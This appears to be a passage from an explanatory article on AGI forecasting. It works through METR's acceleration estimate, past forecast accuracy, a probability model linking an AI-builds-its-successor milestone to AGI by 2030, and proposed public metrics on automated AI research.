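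METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Crediting AI with 80 percent of it in the same way gives a factor between about 1.2 and 2.4. If AI deserves only 44 percent of the credit for a twofold acceleration, as Tadepalli calculated, the factor is about 1.4. Any of these factors would mean that AI is really helping, but the lower ones would have surprised the group much less and should have moved its dates less.

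Patel shortened his forecast largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His revision therefore depends on whether skill at finding proofs carries over to AI research, not on METR's estimate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

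The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd's count. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI's progress, had predicted that models would score only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. They reached 94 percent by September.

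This record is a good reason to distrust a late date based only on how weak AI seems today. It is a poorer guide to when an AI will pass the test, because revenue and benchmark scores can rise steadily, while an AI that does nearly all the work of writing an AGI still fails. The forecasts also covered the same 18 months, so one burst of progress could have made many of them wrong at once. Forecasters who move every date earlier may overcorrect if the next obstacle is a missing idea.

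### What a pass would be worth to a forecaster

A forecaster can combine a milestone with a date for AGI by estimating three probabilities. Let p be the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028, a the chance of AGI by 2030 if that happens, and b the chance of AGI by 2030 if it doesn't. Then

P(AGI by 2030) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In this calculation, judges must be able to declare a "pass" without training the AGI. For example, an AI could pass by building its successor or by writing a codebase that does well in small trials. If judges had to train the AGI first, *a* would be 100 percent by definition.

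Take Clark's 60 percent for p. A forecaster who thinks that engineering is all that remains might set a at 80 percent and b at 20 percent:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Another forecaster expects AGI to need ideas that such an AI could not supply, and sets a at 40 percent and b at 30 percent:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36

The two forecasts differ by 20 percentage points even though both people agree about the milestone. A pass would raise the first forecast from 56 percent to 80 and the second from 36 percent to only 40, while a failure would lower them to 20 and 30 percent.

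A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the 80 and 20 percent estimates are right, learning the milestone's result cuts the expected error by 35 percent, from 0.246 to 0.160. If the estimates are 40 and 30 percent instead, the error falls by only about 1 percent, from 0.230 to 0.228. Running the test early is therefore worthwhile only for someone who believes that AGI is much more likely after a pass than after a failure.

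Arguments about p therefore matter less than they might seem to. If p, the chance of a pass, falls from 60 to 40 percent, the first forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI drops from 56 to 44 percent, but the second's drops only from 36 to 34 percent. To change the second forecaster's mind, someone would have to show that an AI able to build a successor could also find the missing ideas.

### What governments and the public could measure

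Better data from inside the companies would help in estimating all three probabilities. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* considered what evidence would help governments and the public track automated AI research. It describes AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure, run experiments and sometimes propose and test ideas, while people still set the priorities. It warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. The pace of progress is therefore an obvious thing to measure, as is the share of development that AI does without people. The primer adds that the larger this share is, the more each generation of AI shapes the next.

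The Rundown AI asks anyone who claims to have self-improving AI for more specific evidence of how much of the research the AI does, how much time and money it uses, and how much help people give it. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it has begun to publish some of its own figures.

For the test, human help is the most important of these measures and the hardest to report well. OpenAI's figure for tasks of four to eight hours counts any successful task with at least one intervention. Restarting a crashed job and suggesting a different architecture would both count as interventions, but only the second supplies an idea.
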